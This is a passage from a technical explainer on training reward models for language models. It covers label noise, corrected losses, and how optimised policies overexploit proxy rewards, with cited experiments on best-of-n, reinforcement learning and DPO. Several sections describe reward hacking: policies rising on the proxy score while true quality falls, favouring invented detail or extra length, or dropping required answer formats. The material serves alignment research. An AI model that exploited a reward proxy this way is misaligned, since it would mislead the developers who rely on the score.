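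q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½),

so A stays the favourite as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The table shows the margin that a perfectly flexible reward model would learn from unlimited data.

| True margin | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 4.00 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

Wrong labels shrink large margins the most, because at a flip rate of e no margin can exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 when e is 20 per cent. But every margin keeps its sign, so pairwise accuracy, which depends only on the sign, can stay the same while the margins shrink by half. The shrinkage matters when the size of the score is used, as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Temperature scaling won't restore the margins if the comparisons used to set the temperature contain the same errors.

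With limited data, random flips also cause ranking errors. At a flip rate of e, each label on a close pair carries only (1 − 2e)² as much information about the margin as a clean label. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, each carries 36 per cent as much, so estimating the head's weights equally well takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. At 30 per cent, it takes more than six times as many.

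### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Wrong labels in the test set lower the measured accuracy even of a good head. If its true accuracy is a and a share t of the test labels is wrong, independently of the head's own errors, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t.

If 30 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a head that is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of the labels. A perfect head would agree with 70 per cent. Differences between heads also shrink, so a true improvement of 5 points appears as only 2.

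The expected score depends on the assumption that the head's errors are independent of the labelling errors. If all of this head's errors fell on wrongly labelled comparisons, it would score 80 per cent, and if they all fell on correctly labelled ones, it would score 60. Errors coincide when the head has learned the labellers' bias, so a biased head can score higher than an unbiased one. The most direct check is to have several careful people relabel a few hundred test comparisons.

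### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

Wu tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. In four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the response the worker had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. The workers missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In 21 per cent of the swapped trials, their reasons described the response they had rejected. In another 34.5 per cent, the workers did not report the swap, but their reasons fitted their original choice.

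The 91 per cent figure suggests that labellers are unlikely to notice if a fault swaps their answers, and that asking them for reasons is a weak check. It is not an error rate for labels, because labelling software normally stores the choice when the person clicks, and people in this study saw only one response when they explained their choice.

Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. Some models caught the error less often when their earlier reasoning was not in view. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, models changed their answer in a median of 91 per cent of cases. Language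 models are therefore not a simple replacement for unreliable human labellers.

### Margins fall before accuracy does

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped a share of the HH-RLHF training labels and trained two reward models, including their backbones. The mean margin on unaltered test comparisons halved at 16 per cent flipped labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and at 33 per cent for Gemma 2 (2 billion). The formula above predicts that margins halve at 25 per cent for close pairs and earlier for clear ones, so Gemma's margins held up better than predicted. This may be because a single pass through the data did not reach the best fit.

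Accuracy changed much less. It fell by 0.9 points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20 per cent and 4.5 with 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points to about chance. DeBERTa also relied more on length as the flip rate rose. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent flipped.

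Wu then tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest margins left it largely intact. DeBERTa ordered 40 per cent of test pairs differently from the original model after the small-margin reversals, and 23 per cent after the large-margin ones. This result is worrying because labelling errors are most likely on close pairs.

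A linear head might behave differently. When its weights are zero, each comparison pushes them by half its difference vector, so its push toward the true weights is proportional to its true margin. If the margins follow a bell curve around zero and all labels are correct, the clearest 30 per cent of comparisons supply 58 per cent of this push and the closest 30 per cent supply only 7 per cent. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent would leave 86 per cent of the total push, but reversing them on the clearest 30 per cent would push the weights away from the true ones. Wu's models could also change their backbones, and might have learned different features for close and clear pairs.

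Simulations support the concern that wrong labels on clear pairs can harm a small head. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fitted linear models to data in which 5 or 10 per cent of the labels were reversed, all on clear pairs. These errors nearly doubled the average angle between the fitted and true weights, from 0.078 to 0.150 radians.

Wu's last test used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard. Selecting responses with that model raised the gold score by 0.335 over random choice. The gain shrank as more training labels were wrong, and disappeared at 50 per cent. Even with the model trained on random labels, the selected responses scored higher on that same model as n grew, so a rising proxy reward is no evidence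 that selection is working. The gold standard was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so the test measures lost agreement with that model rather than with people.

### Why another study found little damage

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that corrupting a quarter of the labels did little damage. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with random ones or moved them one level up or down. The table gives benchmark accuracy in per cent.

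| Labels corrupted | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25%, at random | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50%, at random | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 100%, at random | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| 100%, by one level | 84.6 | 64.7 |

Most of these corruptions did not reverse a preference. A random draw from seven levels lands on the opposite side only three times in seven, so replacing 25 per cent of the labels reverses about 11 per cent of them. Wu found that accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10 per cent of labels reversed. Moving a label by one level can create or break a tie but never reverses a preference, so it is unsurprising that accuracy held up even when every label moved.

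The two studies also measured different things, and benchmark accuracy would not reveal the shrinking margins that Wu found. Where the measures are comparable, Afsharrad and colleagues saw more damage. Randomly replacing half the labels, which reverses about 21 per cent of them, lowered RewardBench accuracy by 8.6 points, while Wu's models lost 2.5 points with 20 per cent reversed. Dataset size may explain this, since HelpSteer2 has about 8,700 training comparisons and HH-RLHF has 160,800. Small differences in the table mean little, however, because with one-level changes, RewardBench accuracy was higher at 100 per cent corruption (84.6) than at 75 per cent (80.8).

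### Losses that use a flip rate

Researchers developed several corrected losses for direct preference optimisation, but the formulas also work for a reward head. For a margin m, the ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Reversing the label changes the loss to ℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + m.

Label smoothing treats each label as if it were wrong with probability e:

smoothed loss = (1 − e)ℓ(m) + eℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + em.

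The extra term penalises large margins, so the loss on a pair with one label is lowest at a margin of log((1 − e)/e) instead of at infinity. This can prevent overconfidence, but it does not undo the effect of flipped labels. In the earlier example, random errors reduced a margin of 2.20 to 1.05, and smoothing with e = 0.2 would reduce it further, to 0.59.

The unbiased correction, which Chowdhury and others proposed in 2024, does the opposite:

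corrected loss = [(1 − e)ℓ(m) − eℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(m) − em/(1 − 2e).

This corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on correct labels. It is still convex for a linear head, but it falls without limit as a margin grows. The head therefore needs an L2 penalty even more than usual when the data are separable, as they often are with high-dimensional embeddings.

A third option puts the flip rate inside the probability:

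flip-rate likelihood = −log[(1 − 2e)σ(m) + e].

With this loss, labels to which the head assigns a very low probability have little effect on training. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin toward the label when e = 0.2.

| Probability the head gives the label | Ordinary | Smoothed | Unbiased correction | Flip-rate likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.06 |
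| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The flip-rate likelihood is not convex, so the starting weights matter. If the head starts out wrong, the loss can give little weight to the labels that would correct it. Fitting the head with the ordinary loss first gives a safer start.

Luo and colleagues compared some of these losses on simulated linear data with 10 to 40 per cent of labels flipped. In the table, error is the distance between the fitted and true weights divided by the length of the true weights, and angles are in radians.

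| Loss | Error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Error, flips tied to a feature | Angle, flips tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Flip-rate likelihood | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The corrections made the weight vector longer but hardly changed its direction. Only the direction affects how a linear head ranks responses, so correcting for a flip rate does little for best-of-n, though it can help when the size of the margin matters. Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model directly on comparisons with 10 to 30 per cent random flips, and measured its average win rate against a model trained on correct labels. The ordinary loss gave 40.7 per cent, the unbiased correction 45.3 and smoothing 36.8.

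### Filtering out suspicious comparisons

A developer can also drop comparisons in which the head scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. The developer should fit the head on one part of the data and check the labels in another, because the head may have memorised the labels it was fitted on.

Even a perfect head can't tell every flip from a real minority choice. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and 20 per cent of labels flip. When the label favours B, the chance that it flipped is

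0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 per cent.

If people prefer A with probability 0.6 and 20 per cent of labels are flipped at random, a label for B has only a 27 per cent chance of having been flipped, so most of the labels that filtering removes would be correct. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flip from one label per comparison requires true margins of about log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, that is a margin of 9.2, far larger than that of a typical pair. Collecting a second label from another person is often more useful than improving the filter.

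Luo and colleagues' own method gives each comparison a reliability weight instead of dropping it. A label counts fully at a weight of 1, has no influence at 0.5, and is reversed at 0. In simulations where only the labels on clear pairs were flipped, the method found 95 per cent of the flipped labels, and 91 per cent of the labels it flagged had been flipped. On the language model, it found only about 30 per cent of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones.

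Yet the language model trained this way had an average win rate of 54.1 per cent. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did about as well, at 54.0 per cent, although its corrections fell on flipped comparisons no more often than random corrections would. Both methods also beat ordinary training when no flips were added. Much of the gain therefore probably came from something other than finding wrong labels, such as weaker fitting of comparisons that are hard to predict.

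### Graded labels

Labellers can say how much better a response is, which lets the loss give close calls less influence. A soft-label loss turns each grade into a target probability t:

loss = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m).

Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of labeling the strongest preference 0.95 and the weakest 0.65. When the head gives both responses the same score, the gradient on the margin is three times as large for the strongest label as for the weakest, so a mistaken "slightly better" does less harm than a mistaken "much better".

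Developers have to choose these probabilities by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn a set of thresholds ζ from the data, with

P(grade is k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − m).

The thresholds can adjust for a habit that all labellers share, such as avoiding the top grade, but not for labellers who use the grades differently from one another or prefer the wrong response.

The learned thresholds did not always help. On RewardBench, the method scored 84.3 per cent with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 80.2 for the best hand-set alternative. With Zephyr, another language model, it scored 76.8, below the 80.7 of soft labels. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the method's average wrong margin was 87 per cent smaller than that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of this reduction may reflect a smaller scale of scores, because their training penalises large thresholds.

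### Optimal transport

Pan and colleagues look for labels that are out of place among similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, works with a label for each response instead of comparisons. It calculates the cost of matching the label r_i of response i with the head's prediction s_j for response j:

cost = ‖h_i − h_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, s_j).

Here h is the frozen embedding and ℓ is the prediction loss. A match is close if the two responses have similar embeddings and the prediction agrees with the label. Optimal transport finds the closest overall matching of all the labels with all the predictions. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them, leaves out the least close matches, and trains the head on the rest. It repeats the matching as the head improves. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the error rate that Cleanlab estimates.

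The test used a small network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, with 20 per cent of the training labels flipped. The method reduced mean squared error on correct test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Leaving out high-cost matches produced most of the gain, since the errors were still only 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062 without the embedding distance in the cost function.

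The method assumes that responses with similar embeddings deserve similar scores. A correct program and a copy with one bug have similar embeddings but deserve different scores, so the method might discard one of their labels even if both are right. It also fails if labellers make the same mistake on a whole group of similar responses, because the wrong labels then agree with their neighbours. In these tests, the chance that a label was flipped depended at most on the label itself, so the results don't show how well the method handles errors that depend on the response.

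### When errors depend on the pair

If the flip rate varies between pairs, the earlier formula becomes

q − ½ = (1 − 2e(x))(p − ½),

where e(x) is the flip rate for pair x. An average rate of 40 per cent can include pairs with a rate above 50 per cent, and for those the labels favour the wrong response. A loss with one flip rate for the whole dataset can't correct this.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem by flipping labels based on features of each pair, such as response length. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and measured its percentage accuracy on unaltered test comparisons.

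| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Smoothed | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| Unbiased correction | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The last row shows the paper's own method. It predicts each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression and uses that rate in the flip-rate likelihood, so a pair with a predicted rate above one half trains the model against the pair's label. The test suited the method because the artificial flips also came from a logistic model. Real errors may follow patterns that the regression's features miss.

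One such pattern is a preference for longer answers, which causes errors only when the better response is the shorter one. The regression can't identify those pairs by length, because it uses the average length and the size of the difference, which are the same whichever response is better. More generally, no loss can separate a labeller's bias from a real preference using the labels alone, because both produce the same data. To measure the bias, a developer can have careful labellers relabel a random sample and check whether length, position or confident wording influenced the original labels more than the new ones.

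## What happens when the score is optimised

A reward head can fail when its score is optimised, even if its training labels are correct. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour responses with unusually high scores. Some of these responses are good, but others score well only because the head overrates them. Beyond some point, raising the score further lowers true quality, which researchers call overoptimisation. They call the learned score the proxy reward, and they call the standard it approximates the gold reward.

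### Directions the comparisons leave open

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the amount of specific detail in a response and its accuracy. People care only about accuracy, so the true weights are (0, 2). In every training pair, the better-informed response scores one unit higher on both, so every difference vector is (1, 1). People therefore pick that response with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same probability. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of (1, 1), so it arrives at the weights (1, 1).

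This head does as well as the true weights on every pair like those in training, including held-out ones. But a response with 4 more units of invented detail and 1 unit less accuracy scores 3 points higher under the head, while its true quality is 2 points lower. An ordinary improvement of 1 unit each in accuracy and detail raises the head's score by only 2 points, so best-of-n will pick the response with invented detail if the policy ever produces it.

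If v · d = 0 for every training pair, adding v to w leaves all the margins unchanged. A set of 1,000 comparisons covers at most 1,000 independent directions, so an embedding of 2,048 numbers has at least 1,048 about which the labels provide no evidence. A head fitted from zero gives these directions no weight, so it neither rewards nor penalises the policy for moving along them, however bad the responses become.

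Directions in which the training pairs differed only slightly are also risky. The standard error of the weight along one direction is roughly

1 / √(sum over pairs of p(1 − p) · difference²).

With 10,000 comparisons and p(1 − p) of about 0.2, the standard error of the head's weight along a direction in the representation is 0.022 if pairs typically differ by 1 along that direction, and 0.22 if they differ by 0.1. Both weights add the same error, 0.022, to the margin on ordinary pairs, so held-out accuracy can't be used to identify the less certain weight. If the policy moves 5 units, the error in the score is 0.11 along the first direction and 1.1 along the second. Searching for high scores also favours responses whose errors happen to be positive.

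Optimisation of the score is limited because many points in the embedding space may not correspond to any text, and best-of-n can only select from responses that the original policy generates.

### The gold-model experiment

The foundational measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and held out 10% of the pairs for testing. They fine-tuned proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

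One measure of the amount of optimisation is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. This is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over responses sampled from the optimised policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the policy's possible responses that score below the selected one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, and the average of log u is −1/n, so

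KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.17 nats for n = 64. Each further doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats.

### Two curves and their peaks

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

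Here R is the gain over the starting policy, a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off. The constants differ between the two methods and between proxies. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start.

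Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives the position, a/(2b), as the height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

For example, let a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are made-up values, chosen to give round numbers.

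| n | KL divergence | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen responses give 90 per cent of the possible gain, and the curve is so flat near the top that choosing n somewhat too low loses very little of that gain.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest of 10 responses, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. With 100 responses, the proxy's top choice was a passage about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, the top choice was an answer about potholes, which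 the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. A gold model can evidently be wrong too, and this experiment does not measure how far the gold model's scores differ from people's judgements.

### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, and only b fell as the proxies grew.

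More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that threshold, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The threshold may be lower for a head on a strong frozen backbone, since such heads have learned from a few hundred comparisons.

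There is weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If this also holds for heads trained on a frozen model, a developer could use the loss on held-out comparisons to guess which of two heads will fail first under optimisation.

The researchers tried only two sizes of policy. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more.

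Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit of 4 nats that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

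### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

The simplest explanation for disappointing results is that the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. A high score is then partly luck. If X and Z are normally distributed with mean zero, the average gold reward of responses with proxy score s is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When signal and error have equal variance, on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in gold reward. If both variances are 1, the best of 16 responses by proxy score averages 2.5 on the proxy and 1.25 in gold reward. The best of 64 averages about 3.3 and 1.7.

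The gold gain is smaller than the proxy gain, but the fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. The formula therefore cannot explain a decline in gold reward if a developer sees one.

One possibility is that the errors are not normally distributed. Suppose a head scores quality perfectly, except that 1 response in 1,000 has odd formatting that adds 10 points to its score. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses improves quality by about 2.2 on average. Picking from 1,000 improves it by only about 1.4, because the sample then usually contains an oddly formatted response, which gets the highest score whatever its quality.

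Gao and colleagues think the main cause in their experiments is that optimisation leads to responses unlike those in training, and the relationship between score and quality no longer holds for these responses. They call this extremal Goodhart and give length as an example. Suppose the true quality of a response of L hundred words is L − L²/10, which peaks at 500 words. If the training responses have 100 to 300 words, longer ones are always better, so a linear head learns to add about 0.6 points per hundred words and orders every training pair correctly. At 1,000 words, the head adds 6 points, but the true quality is zero.

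*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports training a policy on mathematics problems with a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores the steps of a solution. The policy almost entirely stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and its accuracy fell to 4.3 per cent. Adding a reward for correct answers did not prevent this. One likely reason is that a solution can have good steps without stating an answer in the required form.

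### How much optimisation the data can support

The curves of Gao and colleagues don't provide a rule for how much further a developer can optimise after collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. More precisely, they prove that

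gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses and p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt.

The proof treats optimisation as choosing the best of N random draws. If the draws come from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best is on average at most s√(2 log N) above the mean. Moving a policy by K nats is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of eᴷ draws, which gives a limit of s√(2K). To prove this, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality from information theory, which says that the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

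The data limits the policy because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM.

The researchers also show that a policy can come close to this limit. If a developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, the labels give the complete ranking, and the policy can choose the best response that suits the prompt. For large M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same rate holds when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of always being correct, though reaching it may take more comparisons.

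The limit from the data rises slowly with more comparisons because it depends on the logarithm of their number. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit from 3.26s to 3.90s, an increase of about 20 per cent.

This suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, K can therefore rise by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to M. A developer whose head works best at n = 30 with 2,000 comparisons might try n = 300 with 20,000. Developers can't calculate the starting value of n from this rule, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

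To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the largest gain in gold score that best-of-n reached for any n.

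For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have almost the same shape. With correct labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

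Applying the theory to a reward head requires more caution. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all the others. If that were true, a comparison would give no information about responses outside it, and a head could not score new ones. The theory also gives an upper limit that levels off as K grows, but an actual proxy can fall below that limit and keep falling. The tests did not include human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

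### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. They used DPO and two variants with different losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

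For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the constraint was loose, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n curve.

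Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the same gap in the data that affects a linear head. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. The new policy could therefore give A and B 50 per cent each, or give them 1 per cent each and the unseen response C 98 per cent. A linear head fitted from zero gives no weight to directions the data don't cover. A policy's probabilities, however, must add up to one, so any probability that A and B lose together goes to C.

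Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how often the trained policy ranked pairs correctly and how good its summaries were. The decline remained after they corrected for length, so the policies exploited other features too.

### What researchers have measured for frozen heads

The proxies in the gold-model experiments above were fine-tuned, so their values of a and b do not carry over to a small head on a frozen backbone. It isn't obvious whether such a head would do better or worse. A linear head has few parameters, and small proxies did worse, but those proxies were small language models with poor representations. A head on an 8-billion-parameter backbone uses a far better embedding.

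*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting a curve. Its reward head uses the policy's hidden states from every layer. The head computes a reward and a weight for each token with linear functions, and the score is the weighted average of the rewards. It has 180,000 to 300,000 parameters, depending on the policy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

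| Policy | One response | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |

The one decline, of 1 point, is too small to mean much with 500 test problems. Math-Shepherd, a fully trained 7-billion-parameter reward model, declined more clearly on an easier set of problems. When it chose among responses from Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy fell from 54.8 per cent with 4 responses to 43.4 per cent with 64, below the 53.0 per cent for a single response. The small head's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 87.6 per cent on the same problems, probably because it had trained on Llama-3.2-3B's own solutions. A small head can therefore withstand optimisation better than a large reward model, at least up to 3.17 nats. But Guo and colleagues trained the small head on labels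 of correct and incorrect answers, which are much more reliable than preferences.

Heads on frozen models can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a linear head on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict whether a response meets a written criterion. A policy trained on the head's scores improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on a set of science criteria. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached only 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The head was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on single criteria and received the criterion as input, whereas a preference head has to apply one standard of quality to every response.

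The head in *OR Else* did learn from preference comparisons, and the researchers used it to train policies with ordinary PPO and a modified version. They report only the head's own scores, which ended at 0.195 with ordinary PPO and 0.500 with the modified version. Without a gold standard, we can't tell whether the second policy was better or only exploited the head more. The higher score is not enough evidence, because the proxy reward rose even in Wu's test with random labels. Wang and colleagues did not optimise a policy against the heads when they tested Multi-Head ProbeRM.

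The best-of-500 tests of heads on stored embeddings, described earlier, correspond to a divergence of 5.2 nats, but they used only one value of n, so they don't show whether gold reward peaked at a smaller n. The missing experiment would measure the full curve of gold reward against divergence, both for a head trained on human comparisons and for a backbone fine-tuned on the same data.

A developer can measure the best-of-n part of this curve for a particular head. The first step is to draw N responses to each of a few hundred held-out prompts, score them all with the head, and have a stronger, independent judge score them too. Sorting each prompt's responses from the lowest head score to the highest gives the expected gold reward for every n up to N:

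gold reward at n = Σᵢ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the judge's score for the i-th response in the sorted list and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n responses from N. The fraction is the chance that response i has the highest head score in a random set of n. With three responses and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The judge does almost all the work here, but the developer can reuse its scores to test every other head.

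## Using uncertainty to limit overoptimisation

A head gives every response a single score, even a response unlike anything in its training data. A developer can estimate the uncertainty of each score and subtract a penalty for it, so that optimisation favours high scores that the training data supports. Researchers call the penalised score pessimistic. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, estimating the uncertainty needs only one extra matrix. But the estimate covers only uncertainty about the head's weights, not other sources of error.

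### Why more comparisons may not help

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a linear head on fixed features, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the typical error in the margins of the training pairs shrinks at least as fast as

√(D/n),

where D is the number of dimensions and n is the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the error. With 2,048 dimensions and 40,000 comparisons, the formula gives 0.23, leaving out a constant.

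Accurate margins on the training pairs don't make it safe to choose the highest-scored response. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses and two features that matter. To make their example concrete, suppose an invented source lowers a response's quality by 1 and clear headings raise it by 0.1. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,999 are between a response with both features and one with only the invented source. The last is between the response with only the invented source and a response with neither feature.

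| Response | True quality | Fitted score | Score minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source and headings | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Invented source only | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
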